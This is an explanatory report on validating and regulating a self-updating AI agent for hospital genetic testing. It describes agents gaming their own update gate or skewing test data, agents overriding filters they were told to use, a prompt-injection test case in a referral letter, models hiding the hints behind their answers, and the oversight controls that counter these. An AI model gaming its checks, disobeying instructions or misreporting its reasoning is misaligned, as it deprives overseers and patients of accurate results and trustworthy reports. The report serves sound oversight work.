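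| Modification 2 | Retrain the language model to find more small deletions, at most twice a year, for all hospitals |
| Protocol | Freeze the new version. Test it on cases that nobody has used before, including at least 59 deletions and, for modification 1, samples with 10 to 19 reads. Reject it if it misses any variant, or reports more false variants than the original or current version |
| Impact assessment | A lower depth may produce false variants, so a second method confirms each variant with fewer than 20 reads. Retraining for deletions may harm accuracy on single-letter changes, so the company tests both. It also tests the two modifications together |

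A real plan would need far more detail, but this one is enough to try out four changes.

The first is a new memory entry. System B's note that samples from a certain clinic need a threshold of 10 reads fits modification 1, as long as the company tests it before the agent uses it. A note that one doctor's referrals are usually healthy does not fit, because it could affect how thoroughly the agent searches for variants. The company can plan only for notes that fill in a particular setting within fixed limits, since a free-text note can influence almost anything.

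Next, the agent writes itself a tool that corrects an unfamiliar pattern of sequencing errors. The plan does not cover this tool. The company could have listed a narrow type of tool with an exact test, such as a file converter whose output must contain the same reads as its input. But "any tool that the agent finds useful" isn't a specific modification, and nobody can set acceptance criteria in advance without knowing what the tool will be for.

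A silent model update by the vendor is worse, because the company can't apply a protocol to a change it doesn't know about. The model's name may stay the same after the update. Suzuki saw one model's labels change between days under the same name. The chance that two of its outputs differed was between 1% and 9% within a day, but between 18% and 52% across days. The cause is unknown and may not have been a new model.

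If the vendor announces a replacement model in advance, the change could fit a change control plan, provided the company lists it as a modification and can test the new model while the old one is still running. The company's contract with the vendor should therefore guarantee a fixed version, advance notice of any change and a period when both versions are available. A fixed version only postpones the replacement if the vendor later retires the model. The company could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where the vendor can't change it.

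Retrained weights, modification 2, fit the plan best, even though nobody can check weights by reading them. A PCCP depends on stating the purpose of a change and the test for it in advance, and the company knows both before it starts retraining, although it doesn't know what the new weights will be. When System B writes its own tool, the purpose comes from a case that hadn't arrived when the company wrote the plan. The company can't describe that change in advance, and any wording broad enough to include it is too vague to test.

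### Certifying the update process

If nobody can list an agent's changes, an outside body might instead certify the process that decides which ones to accept. The agent could propose any change, but each one would have to reach the pass mark on a fixed test before it could affect patients.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its own program only after a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh cases.

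They also distinguish evidence about a trained model from evidence about the procedure that trained it. A test of one model does not show that the same procedure will produce good models in future. To certify the procedure from its results, an outside body would have to watch it produce many updates. By the arithmetic used for test cases, showing that at least 95% of its updates are acceptable would take 59 acceptable updates in a row, or about 30 years at two updates a year. Certifying the gate is more practical, because a statistician can work out its error rate from its design.

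Suppose the gate requires 59 correct answers on 59 fresh cases. It wrongly passes an agent with only 95% reliability about 5% of the time. That may sound strict enough, but if 20 unacceptable updates reach the gate over the years, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Good updates don't add to this risk, so the figure depends on how often the agent proposes bad ones, which the laboratory doesn't know in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the chance of error over the whole sequence of updates. If the laboratory expects at most 20 updates and wants no more than a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad one, it can allow each test an error rate of 0.25%. Each test then requires 117 fresh cases, all answered correctly, instead of 59.

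Doubling the cases for each test to 117 would limit how often the hospital could test, because only about 200 of its patients a year carry a harmful variant. Collecting 117 fresh cases would take about seven months, and System B writes notes on 2,000 patients a year. Even if the laboratory bought cases or shared them with other hospitals, it could not come close to testing every note separately.

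If the laboratory doesn't know how many updates to expect, it can give test number *k* an error rate of 0.05 ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests it runs. The first test would need 72 correct cases and the twentieth would need 177. Failed attempts count as tests, and restarting the software must not reset *k*.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a program that solves numerical problems. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight test problems, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one change that was not an improvement. Some of those changes had no effect, so the figure overstates the harm, but it still shows how quickly a small test lets through changes that don't help.

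### Gradual decline and reused tests

The laboratory also has to decide what results would make a new version acceptable. Requiring proof of an improvement is safest, but small improvements are hard to prove. Suppose the old and new versions analyse the same 100 cases, and the new version corrects eight of the old one's errors but introduces two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur 5.5% of the time (56/1,024), so the new version would narrowly fail a test at the 5% level.

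A laboratory might then decide that an update only has to be nearly as good as the version it replaces. This allows a gradual decline that drug researchers call bio-creep. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, 20 updates could lower an agent's accuracy from 98% to 88% without breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep frequently occurred under simple approval rules. The FDA's requirement to compare every version with the original device as well as the latest one is a good defence.

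Reusing test cases weakens the gate in another way. Suppose an unacceptable version fails on three of the 59 cases, and the developers, or the agent itself, find out which three. They can then fix exactly those cases in the next version. After a few rounds, the agent might get all 59 right and still miss one variant in 20 among new patients. The 5% error rate holds only if nobody has adjusted the agent to the test.

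Wu and colleagues show that drawing a new random sample from the same pool each time can support a claim about performance on that pool, but not about cases outside it. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" slows this learning, because each attempt then reveals very little. Replacing old cases with new ones is better, but it requires more patients, and the laboratory is already short of them.

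### What self-improving agents change now

Some current systems that modify themselves already use gates to control the changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes one built at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The system learns which of several short strategy instructions to use, and it can edit the software around its language model, including prompts, tools, memory and a growing library of procedures, but it never changes the model's weights. Each structural edit creates a new version, and a log records whether the gate accepted, held or rejected the change. A laboratory would need much the same records to follow the pipeline guideline.

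Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks that involved repairing real software. The self-improvement features raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result came from a single run. The first gain would fail a 5% gate even if the improved agent had solved every task that the plain one did, because four wins and no losses would occur by chance one time in 16. The second would pass only if the improved agent had no losses. Five wins and no losses have a probability of 1 in 32, but a result at least as good as six wins and one loss has a probability of 1 in 16.

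The gate for edits to the surrounding software did not operate in these runs because it took too long. Those edits are the ones that would matter most in System B. This suggests that developers under time pressure will be tempted to leave gates out, though gates may still work. Sengupta also cautions that the statistical guarantees come from settings where the learner does not influence its own data and tests, and that whether they hold when it does remains an open question.

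### When the agent can influence its own gate

System B has the most direct influence over its test if it can write to the folder that holds the test cases, the pass mark or the count of earlier attempts. It can then pass without getting better, even if it has no intent to deceive. For example, an agent told to fix whatever is blocking an update might conclude that the test is faulty and correct it, as programmers sometimes do with good reason.

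Wu and colleagues therefore put the test, its data and the error budget in a protected layer that no proposed change can bypass or rewrite. Changing the gate requires a separate justification. In the hospital, this could mean running the gate on a different computer, under an account the agent can't use, with a person in charge of changes. Sengupta's system has a similar separation. The agent may write tests to guide its work, but the system measures the final result with separate tests that the agent never uses for guidance.

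Even when the folder is locked, the agent can still influence which cases go into it. Suppose 200 patients carry a harmful variant, 160 of them a single-letter change and 40 a deletion. System B finds all the single-letter changes but only 20 of the deletions, so its true sensitivity is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. The hospital confirms the 180 variants by a second method and adds them to the test set. System B could score 100% when rerun on those cases, because the 20 deletions it missed were never added.

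An update that made the agent worse at finding deletions would also make future tests easier, even if no one tampered with them. The hospital can prevent this by taking its test cases from sources that don't depend on System B, such as another laboratory or a random sample of patients tested by a second method regardless of what the agent reported.

### Resetting memory, staged release and rollback

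The simplest protection is to delete the agent's notes after every patient. Each patient then gets the version the laboratory validated, and System B belongs in the same cell of the table as the fixed agent with random sampling. The hospital loses whatever the agent would have learned, but that probably matters little for a gene panel, where most cases are routine.

One compromise is to let the agent write notes but not use them until they have been tested. About every seven months, when enough fresh cases are available, a bioinformatician could read the proposed notes, discard the doubtful ones and test the rest together as a new version. This turns self-modification into ordinary version control, and one test covers hundreds of notes. However, a useful note may wait months. If the batch fails, the laboratory has to work out which note was responsible, and each further attempt uses up part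 of the error budget.

Staged release means giving a new version to a few patients before the rest. Software companies rely on it because they have millions of users and hear about failures quickly. The hospital tests about 167 patients a month, so giving the new version to 10% of them would cover about 17 in the first month, of whom perhaps two would carry a harmful variant. That is enough to reveal crashes and absurd reports but far too few to measure how often the new version misses variants, so staged release is useful alongside the gate but a poor replacement for it.

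Rollback restores an earlier version after a fault appears. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria and a plan for it. For System B, the laboratory would need a saved copy of every part of the configuration, including the memory. It should restore the whole memory from before the fault, because the agent may have based later notes on a faulty one. If the vendor has since withdrawn the old model, the laboratory can't fully roll back.

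Restoring the software also doesn't correct the reports patients have already received. Suppose a faulty version misses 15% of harmful variants instead of 5%, and the laboratory discovers this after three months, when about 500 patients have received reports. If 50 of those patients have a harmful variant, the fault will have caused about five extra misses. The laboratory has to rerun all 500 stored files on the restored version to find those five people, and then contact their doctors.

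## Assessing an agent's competence as laboratories assess staff

Laboratories assess their staff separately from their methods, so no laboratory revalidates its gene panel each time a bioinformatician learns something. In August 2026, the FDA suggested evaluating generative AI devices in a way similar to staff assessment, and some academics want to license clinical AI much as states license doctors.

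### How laboratories qualify people

CLIA grades tests by complexity, and a gene panel that a laboratory designs itself is a high-complexity test. To run one, a person normally needs at least an associate degree in a laboratory science, which takes about two years of college, or equivalent courses and training. For moderately complex tests, a high school diploma and documented training are enough. A technical supervisor, who needs higher qualifications, then assesses whether each person is competent. The assessment must include six elements:

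1. The supervisor watches the person test patients' samples in the ordinary way.
2. The supervisor monitors how the person records and reports results.
3. The supervisor reviews intermediate results or worksheets, along with records of quality control, proficiency testing and maintenance.
4. The supervisor watches the person maintain instruments and check that they work.
5. The person tests samples whose results the laboratory or an outside body already knows, some of which may be blind.
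6. The supervisor assesses the person's problem-solving skills.

The supervisor must assess a person's competence at least twice in the person's first year of testing patients' samples, and at least once a year after that. If the method or instrument changes, the supervisor must reassess the person on the new one before the person reports any patient's result.

Only the fifth element measures accuracy directly, and a few samples a year cannot show that an analyst's error rate is low. The assessment can be this light because analysts mostly follow methods that the laboratory has validated separately.

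ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to authorise people for particular activities, such as modifying a method, analysing results or approving a report. Its rules are strictest for opinions and interpretations. Only staff authorised to give them may release them, and the laboratory must record their basis. In the food laboratory, one chemist might be authorised to report that rice contains 0.20 milligrams of lead per kilogram, but only a more senior chemist might be authorised to add that the lead probably came from irrigation water.

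Authorising an agent task by task would make sense too. The hospital could let System B list variants but not interpret them, or let it interpret only variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*. But the standard gives this authority only to personnel, so a named person would still have to release any interpretation System B drafted.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the center thinks these devices are distinctive because they accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs, perform several subtasks, and can change whenever someone alters the model, prompts, retrieval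 or guardrails.

Conventional device testing works best when a manufacturer can list the inputs and knows the right output for each, as with a program that accepts one kind of scan and returns a tumour's measurement. A manufacturer can't make such a list for a system that accepts any question. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet either. Innolitics, a consultancy, helps companies get such devices cleared, so it has a commercial interest in how the FDA proceeds.

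The amount of evidence would depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. In the FDA's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although both are only advice. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

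System B's list of variants does not necessarily belong at the safe end of the first axis, even though it directs nobody to do anything. The law firm WSGR points out that the FDA makes an exception for measurement and signal processing, which can carry significant risk if users cannot judge the output for themselves. A geneticist who receives a list without the patient's *BRCA2* variant cannot judge that list.

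The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that they give manufacturers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk. System B is evidence for the first objection, since one could defend placing it near either end of the first axis.

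### Ten elements to test

The FDA calls its approach competency-based. It begins with benchmarking, which means testing the configured device on reusable sets of tasks outside clinical care. The agency would assess the finished device because a score for the language model alone is little help in predicting how a product with its own prompts, tools and safeguards will perform. Innolitics lists the paper's ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The last column below applies each element to the gene panel.

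| Element | What the FDA would look for | A possible test for System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Alerts that come too late, too rarely or too often | A patient referred for breast cancer has a variant linked to bowel cancer |
| Staying within scope | Yielding to hostile prompts or hidden instructions; needless refusals | A referral letter contains a hidden instruction to report no findings |
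| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Two databases disagree about whether a variant is harmful |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors about current guidelines or special populations | A guideline has changed since the model's training |
| Gathering and analysing information | Settling on an answer too soon | The first gene contains a harmful variant, and so does the twentieth |
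| Quantitative analysis | Wrong units, wrong doses, implausible values | A quality file gives an average depth of 27,500 instead of 275 |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging overreliance | A family doctor has to understand the draft report |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Changes across repeated runs, rewordings or input order | The agent gets the same file ten times, with the genes listed in different orders |
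| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some groups | The patient's ancestry is rare in the variant databases |
| Agentic competencies | Plans that exceed safe limits, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check | A variant caller stops halfway and leaves a plausible but incomplete file |

The FDA evidently wrote much of this list for medical chatbots, but a laboratory could use the reliability and agentic elements to decide what to measure under CLIA's catch-all provision.

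They would not determine what score the laboratory should require. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) observes that acceptance criteria should come from a product's design requirements, and that the paper does not explain how to write such criteria for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should come before the discussion of risk and testing. She also suspects that the FDA has merely renamed verification and validation. A laboratory that already knows those terms would probably find the new elements more useful than the new terminology.

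The FDA names three weaknesses of public tests: test cases may appear in the training data, scores may become so high that the test no longer separates good devices from better ones, and the cases may not represent real use. It asks whether qualified outside bodies could keep hidden test sets.

### From benchmarks to patients

Good scores on set tasks may not carry over to a busy hospital, so benchmarking would lead to what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five forms, in rising order of rigor and of patients' exposure to the device:

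1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes real inputs from past patients. For System B, these would be stored sequence files.
2. Shadow deployment is the FDA's name for shadow running.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients. This has little relevance to a gene panel, though a laboratory could write imitation referral letters.
4. In clinician adjudication, experts judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing who or what produced it.
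5. In a prospective study, the device takes part in care under a plan written in advance, in some cases a randomised trial.

A prospective study would not be necessary for every device. That seems right for finding variants, because a second laboratory method can establish which variants a stored sample contains. Interpretations are harder to check, because experts may disagree about a variant and no method settles who is right. For such open-ended outputs, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. The median could be a low standard. If five geneticists misjudge 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 10% of variants, a device that misjudges 4% matches the median, but a hospital that employs either of the two best would do worse by switching to the device.

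WSGR notes that the FDA may sometimes evaluate the clinician and the device together. Their combined performance is often more useful for a hospital to know than the device's alone, provided the geneticists in the study have as little time per report as they do in ordinary work.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once it is on the market. Manufacturers would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

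Innolitics strongly favors the trade, which its author proposed to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. A study done months before release tests one version on one set of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring covers the version that patients get and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

Both points are true, but monitoring finds some errors much more easily than others. If System B reports a harmful variant that isn't there, a confirmatory test will expose the mistake within days. If it misses one, the patient is reassured and may not develop cancer for 20 years, if ever. A clinician who reviews the report won't see the error unless someone has also reanalysed the sample. The trade is therefore reasonable for errors that come to light quickly, but not for missed variants unless the manufacturer pays for independent retesting.

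The FDA also might not go through with it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers.

Japan already has a similar arrangement, a two-stage approval in which a product can enter the market on a first approval but must then gather data from real use to earn the second. According to a report by the PMDA, Japan's device regulator, one program for treating disease and one for diagnosing it have recently passed the first stage. The PMDA also expects evaluations of generative AI devices to draw on real-world data.

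The regulator has had little chance to try out the ideas in its 2026 paper on generative AI devices. Japan had approved 51 AI devices by the end of September 2025, none of them generative, according to slides published by IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators. Kentaro Kato (2026), a PMDA reviewer speaking for himself, said in his talk *How Will Medical Devices Using Generative AI Change Approval Review?* that the agency had almost no experience reviewing generative devices.

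### Information about the underlying model

A company that builds a device on someone else's language model may not know how that model was trained. The FDA has suggested that the model's developer could voluntarily submit a master file, which would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file, with permission, in their own applications. Submitting a file would not mean the model was approved for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product works.

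This would help a company that sells System B to hospitals. It would do very little for a hospital that builds System B itself, because it has no application in which to cite the file and no right to read it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details and asks what would make the scheme worthwhile for them. Device makers could provide some of that incentive by preferring models that have a file.

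### The response so far

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose policy, set expectations for future applications or settle whether the agency has the legal power to carry out these ideas. A manufacturer that ran all ten kinds of test would have no assurance that the agency would accept the results.

The more than 500 comments gave widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the idea of general "competency" and asked the FDA to evaluate specific tasks instead. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate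 their tools. Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors, so a federal test of clinical competence could leave two regulators in charge of the same work.

In early November, the FDA was still only planning a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The policy may take a while, since the agency's 2019 paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Meanwhile, individual decisions may set the precedents. Innolitics describes one from December 2025, in which the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language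 model for conversation but a deterministic protocol underneath. That design is closer to a frozen pipeline than to System B.

### The case for licensing AI like a clinician

According to Innolitics, the FDA drew on three academic articles: a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in 2026, an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* the same year, and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The FDA modeled its approach on the stages of a medical career, which Lenz lists as training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting. An AI system would likewise pass an examination, work under supervision, and keep its license only if it continued to perform well.

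For a laboratory, the argument goes like this:

1. Laboratories are justified in relying on analysts whose every step they cannot specify, because the analysts have passed examinations, worked under supervision and undergone regular reassessment.
2. An agent resembles an analyst in the relevant ways. It handles open-ended cases, chooses its steps, varies and learns.
3. Laboratories would therefore be justified in relying on an agent that had passed the same kinds of assessment.

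The first premise needs qualifying, because analysts usually work within a validated method. A laboratory would not keep a technician who invented a new way to filter variants for each patient, however good their exam results. The comparison therefore suits an agent that chooses among validated methods better than one that writes its own scripts.

The second premise is more doubtful. Assessments of people work partly because of facts about people that are not stated in the rules, and at least four of these facts do not hold for agents.

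An examination predicts how well someone will perform in practice, even though it samples only a small part of what they need to know. Candidates have studied similar courses, so someone who answers the sampled questions well has probably learned the rest. Examiners also take ordinary abilities for granted, so they don't check whether a geneticist can follow a written instruction or remember it an hour later.

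This link between tested and untested abilities does not hold for agents. Some agents in OmicsBench could carry out complex analyses but replaced filters they had been explicitly told to use. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) recalls that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing examination in 2023. That did not make it fit to practise, and the score was weaker evidence of fitness than the same score from a medical student. An examination for agents also has to test ordinary abilities, such as noticing a failed tool, which the FDA's agentic element checks.

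**Different people make different mistakes.** Two geneticists share some training, but one may be weak on deletions and the other careless on Fridays. A second reader therefore catches many of the first reader's errors. Suppose each reader misses a proportion *p* of harmful variants, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss the same variant is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If *p* is 5%, a single reader misses ten of the 200 patients with a harmful variant that the hospital sees each year. Two people whose misses have a correlation of 0.1 would both miss 0.7% of the variants, or between one and two patients. In the VariantBench results, the correlation between two runs of the same agent was about 0.76. Both copies would then miss 3.9%, or about eight patients, so the second copy would catch only about two of the ten patients the first missed.

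A fault also affects more patients when every copy of an agent shares it. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have a certain kind of deletion. An analyst who cannot recognise it, and who handles a tenth of one hospital's cases, will miss two a year. If an update gives System B the same weakness in 50 similar hospitals, it will miss 1,000 a year. The agent might still make fewer errors in total than the analysts it replaced, but a nearby colleague would be unlikely to catch these misses.

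Using a second reader from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In the bone cancer case from VariantBench, two leading agents dropped the same *MAP2* mutation for the same reason. The FDA wants expert adjudicators to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even when the adjudicator is a language model. That is a sensible minimum, because an adjudicator built on the same model could approve the errors it would have made itself.

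One advantage of shared faults is that hospitals can correct them faster than they could correct 50 individual analysts. Once one hospital finds the problem, the other 49 know where to look and can rerun their stored files.

An analyst who hides a mistake can lose a job or a license, and most analysts would also feel terrible about harming a patient. Both are reasons to check a strange result or ask for help. A laboratory can withdraw a bad agent, but the prospect of withdrawal gives no assurance that the agent will be careful. Any deterrent has to act on the companies and people behind the agent, whose legal responsibility is a separate matter. A laboratory can test for the behavior it would expect from a conscientious person by giving the agent cases that it ought to refer to a geneticist and counting how often it does.

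**Assessing staff competence assumes that the person who passed is the person who comes to work.** A geneticist who returns from a training course will still know how to read a deletion. A new model can be better than its predecessor on average but worse at a particular task, so it is more like a new applicant than a returning employee, even if it has the same name.

CLIA's rule that a person needs reassessment when the method or instrument changes is a good starting point for agents, if a new version counts as such a change. CLIA's scheduled assessments are less useful. If the supplier releases a version every three months, each will be replaced before its second assessment is due, so the laboratory should assess each new version instead of waiting for a scheduled date.

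### What a laboratory can do with an agent but not with a person

Defenders of the comparison can reply that laboratories can test an agent far more thoroughly than they can test any employee. No supervisor could ask a bioinformatician to analyse 1,000 test cases before starting the job, but System B could analyse them for $5,000, at $5 per analysis.

The laboratory can also give an agent the same test twice by resetting its memory in between, which wouldn't work with staff because they would remember the files. The supervisor could give the agent 100 files, each with a neutral referral letter, then the same 100 with a letter saying that the patient's mother and sister had breast cancer. If the agent's choice of filters changes more between the two letters than between repeated runs with the same letter, the letter probably caused the change.

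Logging is the other large advantage. A supervisor sees a few hours of an analyst's year, and the analyst knows someone is watching. Software can record every command that System B runs for all 2,000 patients. If a geneticist finds that System B skipped a step in one case, a bioinformatician can search the other 1,999 for the same omission. The log is a reliable record of what the agent did but a much less reliable guide to why, because a model's written explanation may not match what produced its choice.

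These replies largely answer the worry about examinations, because a laboratory that cannot assume an agent has ordinary abilities can test many of them directly. The replies do little about shared errors. Adding 1,000 cases will not reveal a weakness that none of the cases tests, and every copy of the agent will have that weakness.

### The six elements applied to System B

CLIA does not ask anyone to assess software this way, but a hospital could adopt the six elements voluntarily.

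| Element | What the supervisor could do with System B | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watching routine testing | Replay the full logs of ten randomly chosen patients | A log can take almost three hours to read |
| Monitoring records and reports | Use ordinary code to check that every report matches the variant list and names the configuration | Code can't judge whether the wording is misleading |
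| Reviewing intermediate results | Inspect the variants that each filter removed, the control samples and the notes in memory | The agent may save different files in each case |
| Watching maintenance and function checks | Confirm that it uses the approved databases and tools, and stops when one is missing | Staff or the supplier do most of the maintenance |
| Testing known samples | Run stored and blind files, as many times as for a patient | Unpublished cases are limited |
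| Assessing problem-solving | Give it damaged files, conflicting evidence and failed tools | The supervisor has to think of the problems |

Reading ten logs would take about 30 hours, so reviewing four versions a year would take about 120 hours of a qualified person's time. Most hospitals could spare that time, and reading the logs would expose strange choices that happened to produce correct reports. It would not replace the accuracy study, because if System B made a dangerous choice in 1% of cases, ten random logs would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

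Problem-solving is the element that suits an agent best, because handling the unexpected is the main reason to use one. The supervisor should grade what the agent does both when it can solve a problem and when it cannot. In BioAgent Bench, the agent noticed corrupted input files in seven of ten tasks. A new employee who went ahead with three damaged samples out of ten would need more training before working unsupervised, and a hospital could reasonably hold System B to the same standard.

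## Records, quality control and responsibility after release

After a laboratory releases an agent for use on patients' samples, it must still keep records that let an outsider work out what happened, check that results stay good, and have a named person answer for them. Records are easier to collect from agents than from human analysts, but it is harder to say what a signature on a report means when an agent did the analysis.

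### Reconstructing a study

GLP has the strictest rules on records because regulators often examine a study years after the animals have died, when nobody can repeat it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) defines raw data as the original records "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report".

An inspector compares those records with what the laboratory planned to do. The FDA's *Protocol and Conduct* requires the protocol to state the study's objectives and all its methods, and the study director to sign and date every change to it and give the reason. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible and record the date, the reason and the person responsible. If the study director authorises a departure from a standard procedure, the FDA's *Facility Operation* requires the raw data to document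 it.

An agent that improvises would create a lot of paperwork for a study director. If System B wrote a new script for one in ten of 400 rat liver slides, the director would have to authorise 40 departures from the protocol. The protocol could instead list the permitted programs and settings, with software enforcing the list, so that the director would have to judge only the exceptions.

In August 2026, the OECD tightened its expectations for processed data in an answer to a question about databases. A test facility must be able to demonstrate that it can fully reconstruct every step from raw data to results. An agent's scripts should reasonably meet at least the same standard.

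The FDA's main rule for electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11. It applies where another FDA rule requires the record, so it covers the rat study but not ordinarily the hospital's gene panel. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires an audit trail, a secure, computer-generated log of when operators create, change or delete records. The laboratory must keep the log at least as long as the records, and must have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures.

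The rule assumes that the operator is a person. A laboratory should therefore give System B its own account, because if the agent worked under a bioinformatician's login, its actions would be recorded as the bioinformatician's. The agent also must not be able to edit the log. Under OECD guidance described in *GLP*, nobody should be able to switch off an audit trail without leaving a trace in it. The same guidance permits "review by exception", in which a reviewer examines only flagged entries. This is useful when one patient's log takes three hours to read.

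### What to store for one patient

| Record | For one run of System B | What the laboratory loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The sequence files, their checksums and the referral letter | Proof that the agent analysed the right patient's data |
| Model and route | The version, the settings and the service that ran it | The ability to find other patients whose results came from the same system |
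| Prompts | The full text sent at each step, including parts the agent assembled | The instructions that the agent actually received |
| Memory | A copy of the notes as they stood when the run began | A way to tell which notes could have affected this patient |
| Searches | Each query, the reply and the database's version | The evidence behind a classification that the database has since changed |
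| Code | Every script, and the versions of the programs it called | The ability to repeat the calculation |
| Tool outputs | Commands, error messages and intermediate files, including removed variants | The point at which a variant disappeared |
| Abandoned attempts | Results that the agent produced and then discarded | Any sign that it chose a pipeline after seeing the variants |
| Approvals | Who approved the report, when, and what they had on the screen | A fair judgement of whether the reviewer could have caught the error |

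The last row matters because an agent may cite different evidence each time it runs. Suzuki points out that an expert's recorded judgement rests on what the system showed the expert. A signed report without the draft it was based on is therefore an incomplete record of that judgement.

How long records are kept may be a bigger gap than what they contain. CLIA requires laboratories to keep most test records for only two years, but a patient whose *BRCA2* variant was missed may not develop cancer for 20 years.

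### Keeping, replaying and explaining

Suppose a patient whom System B reported as healthy develops breast cancer three years later, and a second laboratory finds a harmful *BRCA2* variant. The hospital can establish from its records alone that the variant had 15 reads, that the agent had set the minimum at 20, and that the filter removed the variant.

The hospital could test whether the record is complete by rerunning the saved commands and scripts without the language model, so the test works even if the model's output varies between runs. Conventional programs should then produce the same list of variants. If they don't, something is missing from the record. The model is needed only to regenerate the agent's choices and the text it wrote.

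Neither exercise shows why the agent chose 20. In their review of bioinformatics agents, Pham and Hy distinguish between these achievements and warn that a system can preserve a replayable computation that supports an unjustified conclusion. They grade the evidence for a workflow in five stages, from an illustrative output to a test on new biological samples. A replayable computation reaches only the third stage.

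GLP mostly requires records that let someone reconstruct what was done, so an agent with good logs can satisfy much of it. The hospital still has a practical reason to want to know why the agent chose 20. If it did so because the sample looked clean, the fault may be in how it judges samples. If it did so because the referral letter made the patient sound healthy, other patients with similar letters may also be at risk.

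### Whether the agent's own account is reliable

The written reasoning filed to explain a model's answer may not reflect what produced that answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it does. The usual test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C, and look at the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. In those cases, faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

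Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. In a 2025 study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

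Providers often hide a model's working notes, so a laboratory may see only its answers, which are the less honest part of the output. By a keyword count in Young's study, acknowledgements of hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user.

The results on medical questions are no better. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions from a medical licensing test. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. All three models are now old, but the result is still concerning because a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis is similar to such a hint.

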